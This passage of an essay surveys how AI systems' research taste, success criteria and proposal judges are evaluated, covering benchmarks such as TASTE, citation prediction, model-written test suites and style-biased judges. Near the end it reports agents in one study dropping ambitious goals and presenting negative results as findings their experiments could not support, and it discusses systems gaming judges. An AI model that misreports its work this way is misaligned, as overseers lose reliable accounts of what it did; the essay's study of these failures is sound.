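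The models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal. Raters were told that every proposal answered its question well enough, so they should focus on the proposal's own merits. On the 18 pairs written for a shared question, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time with the question shown and 47% with it hidden. Across five models, hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. Sticking closely to the question, which helps on most benchmarks, makes models worse at deciding what is worth doing.

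Baig and colleagues also asked the models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The next table shows how five models' answers correlated with their own preferences and with the researchers'.

| The model's view of which proposal is more... | Correlation with its own preference | Correlation with the researchers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
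| Tractable | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novel | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models usually chose the proposal they considered more important, but their judgments of importance predicted the researchers' choices poorly. Their judgments of novelty were better predictors, but the models hardly used them when choosing. So a model could notice a feature that the researchers seemed to value and still answer wrongly because it gave that feature too little weight.

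A difference in priorities doesn't excuse the low scores, because the main test asked each model to predict a particular researcher's scores, not to give its own opinion. Showing the models examples of the researchers' past judgements raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models often drew crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a researcher tended to like.

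### Counting citations

TASTE needed hours of expensive expert time to produce 92 labels. Citation counts are much cheaper to collect because every published paper has one. They also reflect the choices of many researchers.

TastyBench, a small 2025 test of research taste, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Its label is "citation velocity", the rate at which a paper gathers citations over its first 15 months.

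The testers started with 200 papers from early 2024 that had at least 20 citations, and kept 38 on training language models to reason, code and do mathematics. Models read a short description of each paper's approach and chose between papers two at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the papers' real ranking, and longer summaries didn't help much. With the papers' full introductions and methods, which often hint at the results, Gemini's ranking correlated at 0.525 with the real one.

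This was a hard test because the papers were on similar topics and had all attracted some attention already. Small differences within a selected group are difficult to predict, as with the job applicants who were all good solvers. The test also leaves out most of strategic taste, since the papers all had much the same goal.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used far more papers in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. They trained models to choose the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25% instead of 50%.

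The best trained model scored 82.7%, and GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without the special training. On papers from 2025, after the training data ended, the trained model scored 83.1%. These results are much better than TastyBench's, but the task was easier. The citation gaps were large, and an abstract usually reports findings, which someone choosing a project doesn't have yet because the project is still only a plan.

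*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) points to earlier findings that citation counts reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, journal prestige and network effects more than research quality. It therefore tests models on choosing a future direction for a piece of research instead of predicting citations.

Tong and colleagues tried to rule out some of these influences by testing 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same academic, and 245 pairs matched by topic. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the models hadn't simply learned to recognise famous names or fashionable subjects. But these controls can't correct for the difference between citations and practical benefit. If 300 other teams used photographs from the tomato laboratory's work on backgrounds, that work might get 300 citations and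 save ten plants, while a study of how to reach farmers earlier might get 20 citations and save hundreds.

The judge trained on citations also predicted which papers would get more attention online, with 86.3% accuracy. Good papers may attract both citations and attention. The judge may also have learned what makes a paper appealing, which would help it predict either one.

The same kind of model can perform very differently when tested against other records of a paper's reception. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) used the prestige of the journal that published each study. Leading models guided only by a prompt scored near chance. They predicted too many good outcomes and placed too many studies in the middle tiers.

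### Checking which idea worked

For some choices, a tester can find out which idea gave better results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested choices of this kind in AI research in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. A model read about two ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Each pair came from a single published paper, whose results showed which idea had done better.

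Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea that appeared after June 2024, when the training data for the main model, GPT-4.1, ended. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers was right 77% of the time.

On a harder set of 45 pairs about language models, the trained system scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five specialists scored 48.9%. The gap is only seven pairs, but the specialists clearly struggled. Even choosing the best specialist for each topic with hindsight raised the human score only to 60%. Individual specialists agreed with their group's majority about 75% of the time, not far above the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

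*TASTE* reports that its researchers agreed with its labels 77% of the time, so experts may agree fairly well about which proposals they like and still predict poorly which ideas will work. The two studies used different people and tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But a model that disagrees with the experts on *TASTE* isn't necessarily making a worse choice.

Published papers usually report that the new method wins, so a model could do well just by spotting the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea won. They also had a language model suggest other features that might give the answer away, such as complicated mathematics, and kept 289 of them. The system was right 81% of the time on average when a feature pointed to the winning idea, and 68.5% when it pointed to the losing one. The system therefore seems to use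 some superficial clues, but it doesn't depend on them.

The most realistic check used 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas that other researchers had spent about 103 hours each carrying out. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is only weak evidence that the skill extends to new ideas.

Even a perfect score would mostly show tactical taste, because knowing which of two tricks is better at fooling a chatbot doesn't help anyone decide whether to study tricks at all. Of the three criteria, the label provides some information about tractability but almost none about importance. Results also exist only for ideas that somebody tried.

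*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) took its outcomes from public leaderboards instead. The small models it trained matched or beat leading general models, though any leaderboard errors would also affect the labels.

### Pretending not to know the future

If a test uses past research choices, the tester has to keep the model from using information about later events. For example, a tester might ask a model to decide, as if it were 2019, whether a laboratory should work on mRNA vaccines. Answering "yes" would not show foresight, because the model's training data covers the pandemic.

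*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that telling a model to ignore later events often fails, because knowledge of those events is so closely related to the prediction. Deleting that knowledge isn't a solution either, since a model may need the same fact for a question set in 2021 that it shouldn't use for one set in 2019. Across three prediction tasks, later knowledge leaked into 2% to 13% of the models' reasoning. Training them to use only what was known by each question's date reduced this to between 0.6% and 3.7%.

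It is safer to use choices made after the model's training data ended, as Wen and colleagues did. But a newer model may have read about the outcomes, so the tester has to keep finding more recent choices.

### Better than a detour

Anthropic's next-step test covers smaller choices. It compares Claude's suggestions during research sessions with what the company's researchers did. Each model received only the work up to the moment of choice, while the judge, another Claude, had information about how the session ended.

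When a researcher had taken a detour, the judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's move 51% of the time, and the suggestion from the later Mythos Preview 64% of the time. When the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The same level of ability could produce both sets of figures, even though one seems to show that the best model chooses better than researchers and the other that models choose much worse. Suppose every move is either good or poor, and the judge picks at random when two are equally good. A model that suggests a good move a third of the time would beat a poor human move in 67% of cases and a good one in 17%, which is close to the real figures.

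In this simplified picture, the model chooses better than the researcher only if the researcher makes a good move less than a third of the time. A model that never made a good suggestion would still win half of the detours, so Opus 4.5's 51% doesn't show that it had caught up with the researchers. Anthropic says the detours aren't a like-for-like comparison with people, and uses them mainly to compare models with each other. For that purpose, the rise from 51% to 64% is encouraging.

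Hindsight probably also exaggerates the difference between the two sets. The judge could see what happened after the researcher's move, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. This would make the suggestion look better when the judge knew the researcher's move had wasted time, and worse when the judge knew the move had worked.

Results from the other tests can differ and still be consistent, for similar reasons. GPT-5.4 did very well at predicting citations, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than guessing on *TASTE*. Predicting what thousands of researchers will cite is a different task from predicting what a particular researcher would recommend to a team of two with four months to work. A model might also be good at tactical choices within an investigation but poor at deciding what to investigate.

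### Judging an idea and having one

Most of these tests give the model options to choose from, but a system could be an excellent judge of other people's proposals and never think of a good one itself. It could also produce a few brilliant ideas among hundreds of dull ones and be unable to tell them apart.

Suppose a system writes 32 proposals, one of which is excellent, and a judge compares them in a knockout tournament. The excellent proposal has to win five rounds. If the judge tosses a coin each time, the proposal has a 3% chance of winning the tournament. If the judge recognises it in 60% of comparisons, the chance is 8%, and at 77% it is only 27%. So a judge has to be very reliable to make up for a system that rarely has good ideas, and even a perfect judge can't help if none of the 32 proposals is excellent.

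In a small blind trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues had a language model write 40 safety proposals and chose two by hand. They submitted both to a real meeting that was selecting projects for research fellows. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The reviewers didn't notice that a model had written them. Two proposals are far too few to measure the model's ability, but the result shows how unreliable selection can be, because the team had picked the last-placed proposal as one of the best two out of 40.

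Tong and colleagues, who define judging and proposing separately, also trained a model to propose follow-ups to published papers, with their citation judge supplying the reward. Three other language models voted on which idea would have more impact, though nobody carried out any of the ideas, and they chose the trained model's over its untrained version's 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from an ordinary model that hadn't learned from citations, the figure was still 73%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on learning what researchers cite, and some of it may come from learning to produce ideas that language models rate highly.

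*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had several programs write astronomy questions as of 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024, then checked whether papers from the following four years addressed them. For a program based on GPT-4.1, later papers engaged with 92% to 98% of the questions at every date but answered only about 15% of them.

The program's questions were very broad, scoring about 1.1 out of 3 for specificity. A question like "How do galaxies form?" is relevant to much future astronomy, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do next. The program did no better on dates it had read about than on 2024, when most of the future was unknown to it. About 15% of its questions got answers in each case, although the last period was incomplete.

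A low match with later research is harder to interpret. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures whether AI systems anticipate the problems and methods that researchers later choose. It uses later papers as a record of those choices, without assuming that the choices were good. A proposal that matches no later paper might be a valuable idea that everyone missed. But in a blind comparison, experts judged the AI systems' unmatched proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers, so different taste doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The experts were again predicting success, though, and someone would have to carry out the proposals to test those predictions.

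## Testing the definition of success

After choosing a problem, a laboratory must still decide what would count as solving it. In the tomato example, the AI system defined success as 90% accuracy on photographs from new farms, although even perfect accuracy would have saved at most ten plants. A tester can examine the skill of defining success separately by having a system write a success criterion and checking whether that criterion distinguishes good results from bad ones.

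Suppose the laboratory starts again from its real aim, which is for farmers to lose fewer tomato plants to disease. To turn this into a success criterion, it has to make at least five choices:

- The quantity to measure. Plants lost is closer to the aim than accuracy, but harder to count.
- The population. Farmers who send in photographs may be unusually attentive, so a tool that works for them might not work for others.
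- The time horizon. A spray may work for one season and then fail as the fungus becomes resistant.
- The threshold. A 1% fall in losses might not justify the cost of the project.
- The treatment of harms. Telling every farmer to spray every week might save the most plants, but it would waste money and pollute rivers.

The laboratory might decide that the tool succeeds if, over the next two seasons, farms with it lose at least 20% fewer plants to disease than similar farms without it, and use no more spray. Someone else could reasonably change any part of this definition.

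### What counts as a good lead

Companies often make these choices according to what data they have. Passi and Barocas followed a project at a company they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit. CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of these "leads" so that dealers would keep buying them.

Some staff thought a lead's quality depended on the person's salary, and others thought it depended on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead for a dealer was someone that dealer would finance, so the task was to match people with dealers. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed, and the data scientists said they couldn't match them without this information.

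The team then turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, such as 476 to 525. Market research and word of mouth suggested that people above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team defined a good lead as anyone with a score above 500. But many people were in the range that straddled 500, and the models classified them barely better than chance. The company later halted the project.

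By then, a credit score was a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was a proxy for quality. Even a perfect model might have done little to keep dealers as customers.

CarCorp's leads had credit scores between roughly 300 and 600, while the full range runs from 300 to 850. One analyst thought a model could probably tell good credit from bad across the full range, so a test on the general public would have made the model look much more useful to CarCorp than it was.

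### Predicting cost instead of need

CarCorp's project failed visibly because the models were inaccurate. A bad success criterion is harder to notice when the model does well on it.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm gave every patient a risk score, and at the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme.

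The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted medical costs. The task was well-posed, since insurance claims recorded the costs and anyone with the data could check the predictions. Cost also seems a sensible stand-in for need, because sick people tend to require expensive care.

However, Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. In the hospital's data, Black patients cost 12% more than White patients on average but had 58% more active chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that remedying this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

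Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this error of the third kind. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the cost predictions were equally good for Black and White patients, so even checking accuracy separately for each group would not have revealed the problem. According to the trade publication HealthExec, the researchers reduced the bias by 84% when they retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost instead.

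Even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, but someone with six illnesses and excellent doctors might gain less from an extra nurse than someone with three untreated illnesses. The shop's churn model had the same weakness, since it didn't show which customers an offer would persuade to stay.

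*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a simple check of whether a proposed target predicts related outcomes. Cost might have passed this check because it rises with illness. To find the problem, a tester would also have had to check whether Black and White patients with the same predicted cost were equally sick.

### Tests that reject correct programs

AI systems now write success criteria too, and software tests are among the easiest of these to check. A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs, so a suite of tests defines which programs count as correct. *FEM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of scientific programming, requires model-written tests to accept a reference program and reject programs known to be wrong. The first requirement is necessary because a suite that rejected every program would still meet the second.

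In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write test suites from the descriptions of 164 programming problems, then ran the suites on 1,560 correct programs and 904 faulty ones. Suites from four Qwen2.5 models rejected 94% to 98% of the faulty programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones.

The usual cause was a wrong expected answer. For example, a test might require a program to find four vowels in "banana". In a separate experiment with one of the models, 70% of the test suites ran properly but had this fault.

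A tester can catch most bad test suites by running each one on a program known to be correct and discarding any suite that rejects it. For the Qwen models, this check reduced wrongful rejections of other correct programs from 58–81% to about 5% or less, but only 20–39% of the suites passed it.

Chen and colleagues got better results by repairing the suites, replacing each wrong expected answer with the output of the known-correct program. For one model, the share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%, and these still caught about 95% of the faulty programs. The model was therefore good at choosing what to check but bad at working out the correct result.

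The Qwen models are fairly old, and they wrote their tests without reasoning first. When newer models were allowed to reason first, a version of Claude Opus became nearly as good at writing tests as at judging individual programs, but GPT-5.1 didn't improve at writing tests.

A badly chosen threshold can also spoil a test. In an example from *QTestBench* (2026), which covers code for quantum computers, a model-written test rejected a correct human solution because a small numerical difference slightly exceeded the test's tolerance.

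### Specifications that differ from the reference

A formal specification states in logic what a program must do for every permitted input, whereas a test suite checks the program on only some of them. In *CLEVER* (2025), a model reads a plain-English description of a programming problem and writes a specification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It must then prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference specification that it couldn't see while writing. In the original evaluation, the best system did this for only 3 of 161 problems.

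*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with newer systems. The best one, based on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote specifications that matched the reference for 67 problems over several attempts. But when it compared its specifications with the descriptions, it found at least one valid reading for 159 of the problems. The system made these judgements itself, although the researchers inspected them.

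Most of the gap came from the references. The audit found that 80 were arguably wrong, and CLEVER reviewed and accepted every finding. Some references said "and" where they should have said "if". For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list should say that *if* the list contains any numbers, the result is the largest. If it says that the list contains numbers *and* the result is the largest, no program can satisfy it when the list is empty.

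For another 13 problems, the reference was sound but the description allowed a different reading, most often of how the program should handle unusual inputs. If a description doesn't mention empty lists, one author might let the program return anything and another might require it to return zero. Their criteria would cover different cases, and both authors could defend their choice.

*CodeSpecBench* (2026) instead tests whether a specification accepts examples of correct inputs and outputs and rejects incorrect ones, some of which come from faulty programs. Two different specifications can both pass if they agree on the examples.

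### Rubrics compared with experts

Grading free-form work usually requires a rubric, a list of criteria for awarding marks. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared marks based on an automatically generated rubric with marks from experts who had written their own rubrics. On ten assignments, the automatic and human scores were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human scores. The correlation between the automatic and human scores was 0.54.

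These results suggest that the generated rubric was nearly as good as another expert's, but the sample is tiny. The percentages correspond to 4 of the 10 assignments and 14 of 30 pairs of human scores. The experts' rubrics also varied in length, averaging about 11 criteria and typically differing by three or four between two experts marking the same work.

Generated rubrics can also miss details that matter to specialists. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured some of the general intent of human-written medical rubrics but left out detailed clinical criteria. A generated rubric for headache advice might reward a clear explanation without checking whether the reply asked if the headache started suddenly, a possible sign of bleeding in the brain.

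Making a rubric clearer doesn't necessarily fix this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that when researchers clarified rubrics without using human labels, model judges agreed with each other more often but didn't agree more with people. If a rubric leaves out sudden onset, every judge can apply it the same way and still miss the bleed.

### A metric for ten finished projects

For a metric that ranks projects, the comparison can be with what the projects eventually achieved. Suppose the tomato laboratory has finished ten projects, each of which gave farmers a different diagnosis tool. An AI system proposes judging future projects by the number of diagnoses in the first month, because the laboratory would otherwise have to wait a year to count the plants saved. The laboratory tries the metric on its past projects:

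| Project | Diagnoses in the first month | Plants saved in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 310 |
| B | 820 | 340 |
| C | 700 | 260 |
| D | 610 | 150 |
| E | 560 | 220 |
| F | 480 | 180 |
| G | 350 | 90 |
| H | 300 | 120 |
| I | 210 | 40 |
| J | 150 | 60 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. If *d* is the difference between a project's two ranks and *n* is the number of projects, the correlation is

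1 − 6Σ*d*²/[*n*(*n*² − 1)].

Project D, for example, ranks fourth for diagnoses and sixth for plants saved, so its *d*² is 4. The total for all ten projects is 12, which gives a correlation of 1 − 72/990, or 0.93, and makes the metric look excellent.

Now suppose the laboratory repeats all ten projects and promises more money to the teams with the most diagnoses. Teams F to J make their tools diagnose every stored photograph again each night, which adds 1,000 diagnoses to each of their totals but doesn't save any more plants. F now ranks first and E last, and the correlation falls to −0.47. If the laboratory funded the top five projects by this metric, it would choose the five that the original metric had ranked lowest.

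The original test couldn't have revealed this, even with a thousand past projects. Diagnoses had predicted saved plants because farmers asked for one when they were worried about a plant. Once the teams had a reason to produce diagnoses for their own sake, diagnoses stopped predicting saved plants. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

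The laboratory could have borrowed a method from software testing and added some deliberately bad projects to the comparison. If one of them had been a tool that repeated its diagnoses every night, the metric would have ranked it highly and the laboratory would have seen the problem. But this method works only for tricks that somebody thinks of in advance.

A metric can also mislead without anyone trying to game it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) considers models that help judges estimate whether someone will commit another crime. Developers usually train these models on arrests.

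Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again, so adding neighbourhood to a model improves its predictions of arrests. But the same arrest record probably reflects fewer crimes in a heavily policed area. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, adding it makes predictions of crime worse. A developer who uses arrest data to compare models with and without neighbourhood will therefore choose the one that is worse at predicting crime.

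A model can learn the faults of the criterion it is trained on. On a task whose correct answers were all known, Chen and colleagues trained a model using rewards based on an answer key written by another model. The key contained about 93% of the correct answers, and the trained model was 1.9 percentage points less accurate than one trained with a complete key.

### When people disagree about success

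All these tests compare a proposed criterion with something people already trust, such as a correct program, a reference specification, an expert's marks or the number of plants saved. *VERINA* (2025), another benchmark of program specifications, argues that developers who already have a sound reference have little reason to generate another. That is a fair point about practical use, but a test can still be informative when the examiner knows the answer, as in a school exam. The difficulty is deciding how far a good result applies to cases where nobody knows the answer.

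In the tomato example, the metric's correlation of 0.93 depends on counting saved plants as success. Someone who cared more about farmers' incomes or clean rivers might rank the same ten projects differently, and the correlation could then be much lower.

CarCorp's two definitions of a good lead also favoured different people. Matching borrowers with dealers would have given most borrowers some chance of a loan, but it would have repeated any biases in the dealers' past decisions. The cut-off at 500 would have excluded everyone below it, even people some dealers might have financed, but it might also have encouraged dealers to consider borrowers unlike those they had financed before.

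Passi and Barocas argue that either definition could be better, depending on whether the goal is to give each borrower the best chance of a loan or to reduce dealers' biases. More data on past loans wouldn't settle this, because people disagree about whether dealers made those loans fairly. A tester could still check whether an AI system pointed out the choice and explained who would lose under each definition.

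## How judges of problem formulations can be gamed

A judge who reads a research proposal has no outcome to check, whereas a program that marks a churn prediction can compare it with whether the customer stayed or left. *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review* notes that grant reviewers have to forecast likely results instead of evaluating finished work. They can only score how promising a project looks, and some features make a project look promising without making it better.

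Judge gaming means raising a judge's score through features like these. It doesn't require dishonesty. An AI system trained on a judge's scores will learn whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. Even choosing the highest-scoring proposal from a large set favours proposals the judge has overrated.

### The best-scored of 80 proposals

Suppose the tomato laboratory has 80 proposals and one judge. Each score is the proposal's quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Let one unit be the standard deviation of quality, and let the average proposal score 0.

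The highest of 80 random values from a bell curve is on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The variances of quality and error add up, so the standard deviation of the scores is √2, or about 1.41, and the top score should be about 2.43 × 1.41 = 3.4. Only half the variance in scores comes from quality, so on average only half of a proposal's lead over the mean does too. The winner is about 1.7 units better than average, and the other 1.7 units of its score come from error.

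This is still much better than choosing at random, and even a perfect judge would gain only 2.4 units. But the laboratory will expect a project twice as far above average as the one it gets.

Equal variances are a reasonable assumption for a human reviewer. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analysed about 6,000 review scores from the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It estimated a variance of 1.28 for the opinion shared by a paper's reviewers and 1.27 for each reviewer's personal opinion.

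Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The table shows the winner's expected score, followed by its expected quality, when the laboratory averages several judges' scores. In the middle column, half of each judge's error variance comes from an error that all the judges share.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4, 1.7 | 3.4, 1.7 | 3.4, 1.7 |
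| 4 | 2.7, 2.2 | 3.1, 1.9 | 3.4, 1.7 |
| 16 | 2.5, 2.4 | 3.0, 2.0 | 3.4, 1.7 |

Sixteen judges are nearly as good as a perfect one if their errors are independent, but no better than a single judge if they share all their errors. Judges who share all their errors also agree perfectly, which the laboratory might take as a reason for confidence.

The same arithmetic explains why a tester should use one judge to train a system or select its proposals, and another to test the result. A second judge whose errors are independent of the first's will give the winner about 1.7 on average, the true figure, while one that makes the same errors will give it 3.4 again. The second judge costs extra, and testers have to keep it out of training and selection, or its errors will start to affect the choice too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats both the correlation between judges'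 errors and the improvement from combining judges as part of their reliability.

### Two model judges with the same preference

Models from two different companies may not make independent errors. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) used language models to reconstruct the research questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. Other models then read the earlier work that influenced each paper and wrote five questions of their own.

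In 50 cases, two human experts and two model judges compared the authors' question with the best of five questions from GPT-5.5. They rated how far each question went beyond the obvious next step. The experts did not know which question was which.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
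| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The selection effect could explain part of the models' preference. If a judge scored six equally good questions at random, with no ties, one of GPT-5.5's five would come first 83% of the time. But the experts' opposite preference suggests that the winning questions weren't really less obvious. However, the experts might have recognised some of the questions behind well-known papers, which could have affected their ratings.

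The two models gave the same verdict in 52% of cases, but about 47% agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each one chose each answer. Their agreement therefore came more from a general tendency to favor GPT-5.5's questions than from judging the same individual questions to be good.

Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 beat the authors on this measure in 79% of cases when Gemini was the only judge, and in 49% when both judges had to prefer its question. It still lost in only 14% of cases, even though a loss required just one judge to prefer the authors' question. Adding a second judge reduced GPT-5.5's apparent advantage but did not reveal that the experts would reverse it.

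The experts complained that many generated questions sounded like gaps in the literature but were narrow and stuck too closely to the source papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had Gemini rate the questions for this weakness, the ratings largely supported the complaint. On a scale from 0 to 3 for dependence on one source, the authors' questions averaged 0.47, while even each model's broadest questions averaged between 1.0 and 1.55. Asking a judge about a specific weakness is an easy defence, but the experts had to identify the weakness first. An automatic comparison of the wording would have missed it, because the authors' questions were more similar to the source papers than the models' were.

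### Impressive wording

A proposal can also get a higher score for the way its author describes it. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took ideas from 600 conference papers and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding a grand vision or expressing more confidence. Others removed the substance or introduced a logical flaw, and some of these also had impressive wording.

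Four general-purpose models scored a plain, sound idea above a weak but impressive one in only 55% of comparisons. Ties counted as failures, so this figure can't be compared directly with guessing, but a judge that often ties these ideas is little help in choosing between them. Qwen3.5-4B succeeded in 85% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the background literature it received, while Llama-3.1-8B never succeeded in more than 25%. None of the four was among the strongest models available, so these figures may not apply to the best current judges.

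Rewrites meant to change only the style of ideas also affected which ones made a shortlist, changing about 5% of the places in a top five and 16% in a top 30. Some sensitivity to style is reasonable, since clarity, the quality that style affected most, was one of the five that the judges scored. People who checked 320 of the rewrites found that about 7% had changed the substance.

Confident wording can affect verdicts on complete papers too. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote papers to sound either more confident or less confident while preserving their scientific content. Model reviewers preferred the more confident versions, and the change in wording often moved a paper across the acceptance threshold.

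Human reviewers may have a similar weakness. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that grant proposals with more promotional language were more likely to get funding. This is only a correlation, and researchers with better projects may write about them more enthusiastically.

One simple defence, telling the judges to consider the influence of style, raised their success rate only from 55% to 57%. Ji and colleagues instead trained a small model to identify each proposal's style and warn the judges about it, and the judges then preferred the sound idea 90% of the time. The warnings hardly changed how much style affected scores, so most of the improvement came from the judges noticing missing or faulty substance.

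This defence requires training examples and an extra model, and it may work less well on styles the examples don't cover. Stronger warnings can also make judges overcorrect. When a larger general-purpose model wrote the warnings, the judges preferred the sound idea 85% of the time, but changes in style alone affected their scores nearly twice as much as before.

The weak versions also show why testers should plant bad proposals among the real ones. In one setting, OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, gave nearly everything the same score. Rewriting an idea therefore changed its score by an average of only 0.08 points, and the model never scored a better version above a deliberately weakened one. Without the weakened versions, it would have looked like an excellent judge, almost unaffected by style.

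Planting proposals takes work because someone has to write them and check that they are worse. Like the bad projects that could have exposed the tomato laboratory's metric, planted proposals catch only tricks that somebody has thought of.

### Old ideas under new names

A familiar idea can look original if the proposal gives it a new name. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for earlier sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. Most of the documents were new proposals written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 were examples that earlier projects had published to demonstrate their systems.

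The experts flagged a document if its method matched one or two earlier papers almost step by step, or if it borrowed a significant part from two or three papers without credit. They flagged 36% of the documents. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed the claims for 24% of all the documents. Some of the other claims were unconfirmed only because the authors didn't reply.

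One proposal for measuring a language model's uncertainty introduced a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had used the same structure and called it a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly items are connected. Expert reviewers in a previous study had read the proposal without noticing the match, probably because the study asked them to rate its novelty and feasibility, not to look for a source.

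Searching on the assumption that a source exists is therefore a useful defence, but it takes hours of expert time and may encourage false accusations. In four cases, the supposed source's authors lowered the experts' similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale.

Automatic searches are cheaper but miss many sources. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas in 480 papers as new proposals, then tested whether models could find the originals through an academic search engine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 51% of the copied proposals and GPT-4o identified 69%. When the models were also given the original paper, each recognised about 89% of the copies, so finding the source was harder than comparing it with the proposal. The academic search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism detector Turnitin found none of the originals for a sample of 36 proposals.

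These models are now old, and newer ones may search better. The test also contained only copied proposals, so it gives no false-alarm rate for original ideas.

Giving a model the related papers doesn't ensure that it judges novelty correctly either. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models with access to related work still tended to avoid calling an idea "not novel". *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six model judges and found that small changes to their instructions could greatly change their accuracy, especially when some of the ideas were AI-generated.

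### Questions that are easy to answer successfully

A proposal may also score well because its author has chosen a modest goal. Suppose one tomato project has a 90% chance of saving 10 plants and another has a 30% chance of saving 200. A judge who cares mainly about whether a project succeeds will prefer the first, even though it would save 9 plants on average and the second would save 60.

An even safer project would be to test whether the background of a photograph affects the diagnosis under *any* conditions. Almost any experiment could produce something to report, and the laboratory could call the project a success without helping any farmers.

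There is some evidence that AI agents drift towards goals like these. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours. They later presented negative results as real findings, although their experiments were too small to support those findings.

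This is limited evidence about choosing easy questions, because there were only two projects and people had supplied the main questions. The agents also didn't fool their judges. The human authors rejected both papers, and none of the dozens of rounds of automated review ended in acceptance. The agents responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats, not by changing the research.

One defence is to decide the smallest worthwhile result before reading the proposals. The laboratory could require a plausible way to save at least 50 plants a year, which would rule out the question about backgrounds. CruxBench similarly removes the advantage of being vague by scoring unresolvable questions as zero. But a fixed threshold may exclude basic research whose benefits nobody can estimate yet. The laboratory also has to choose a good measure, and counting saved plants won't suit every project.

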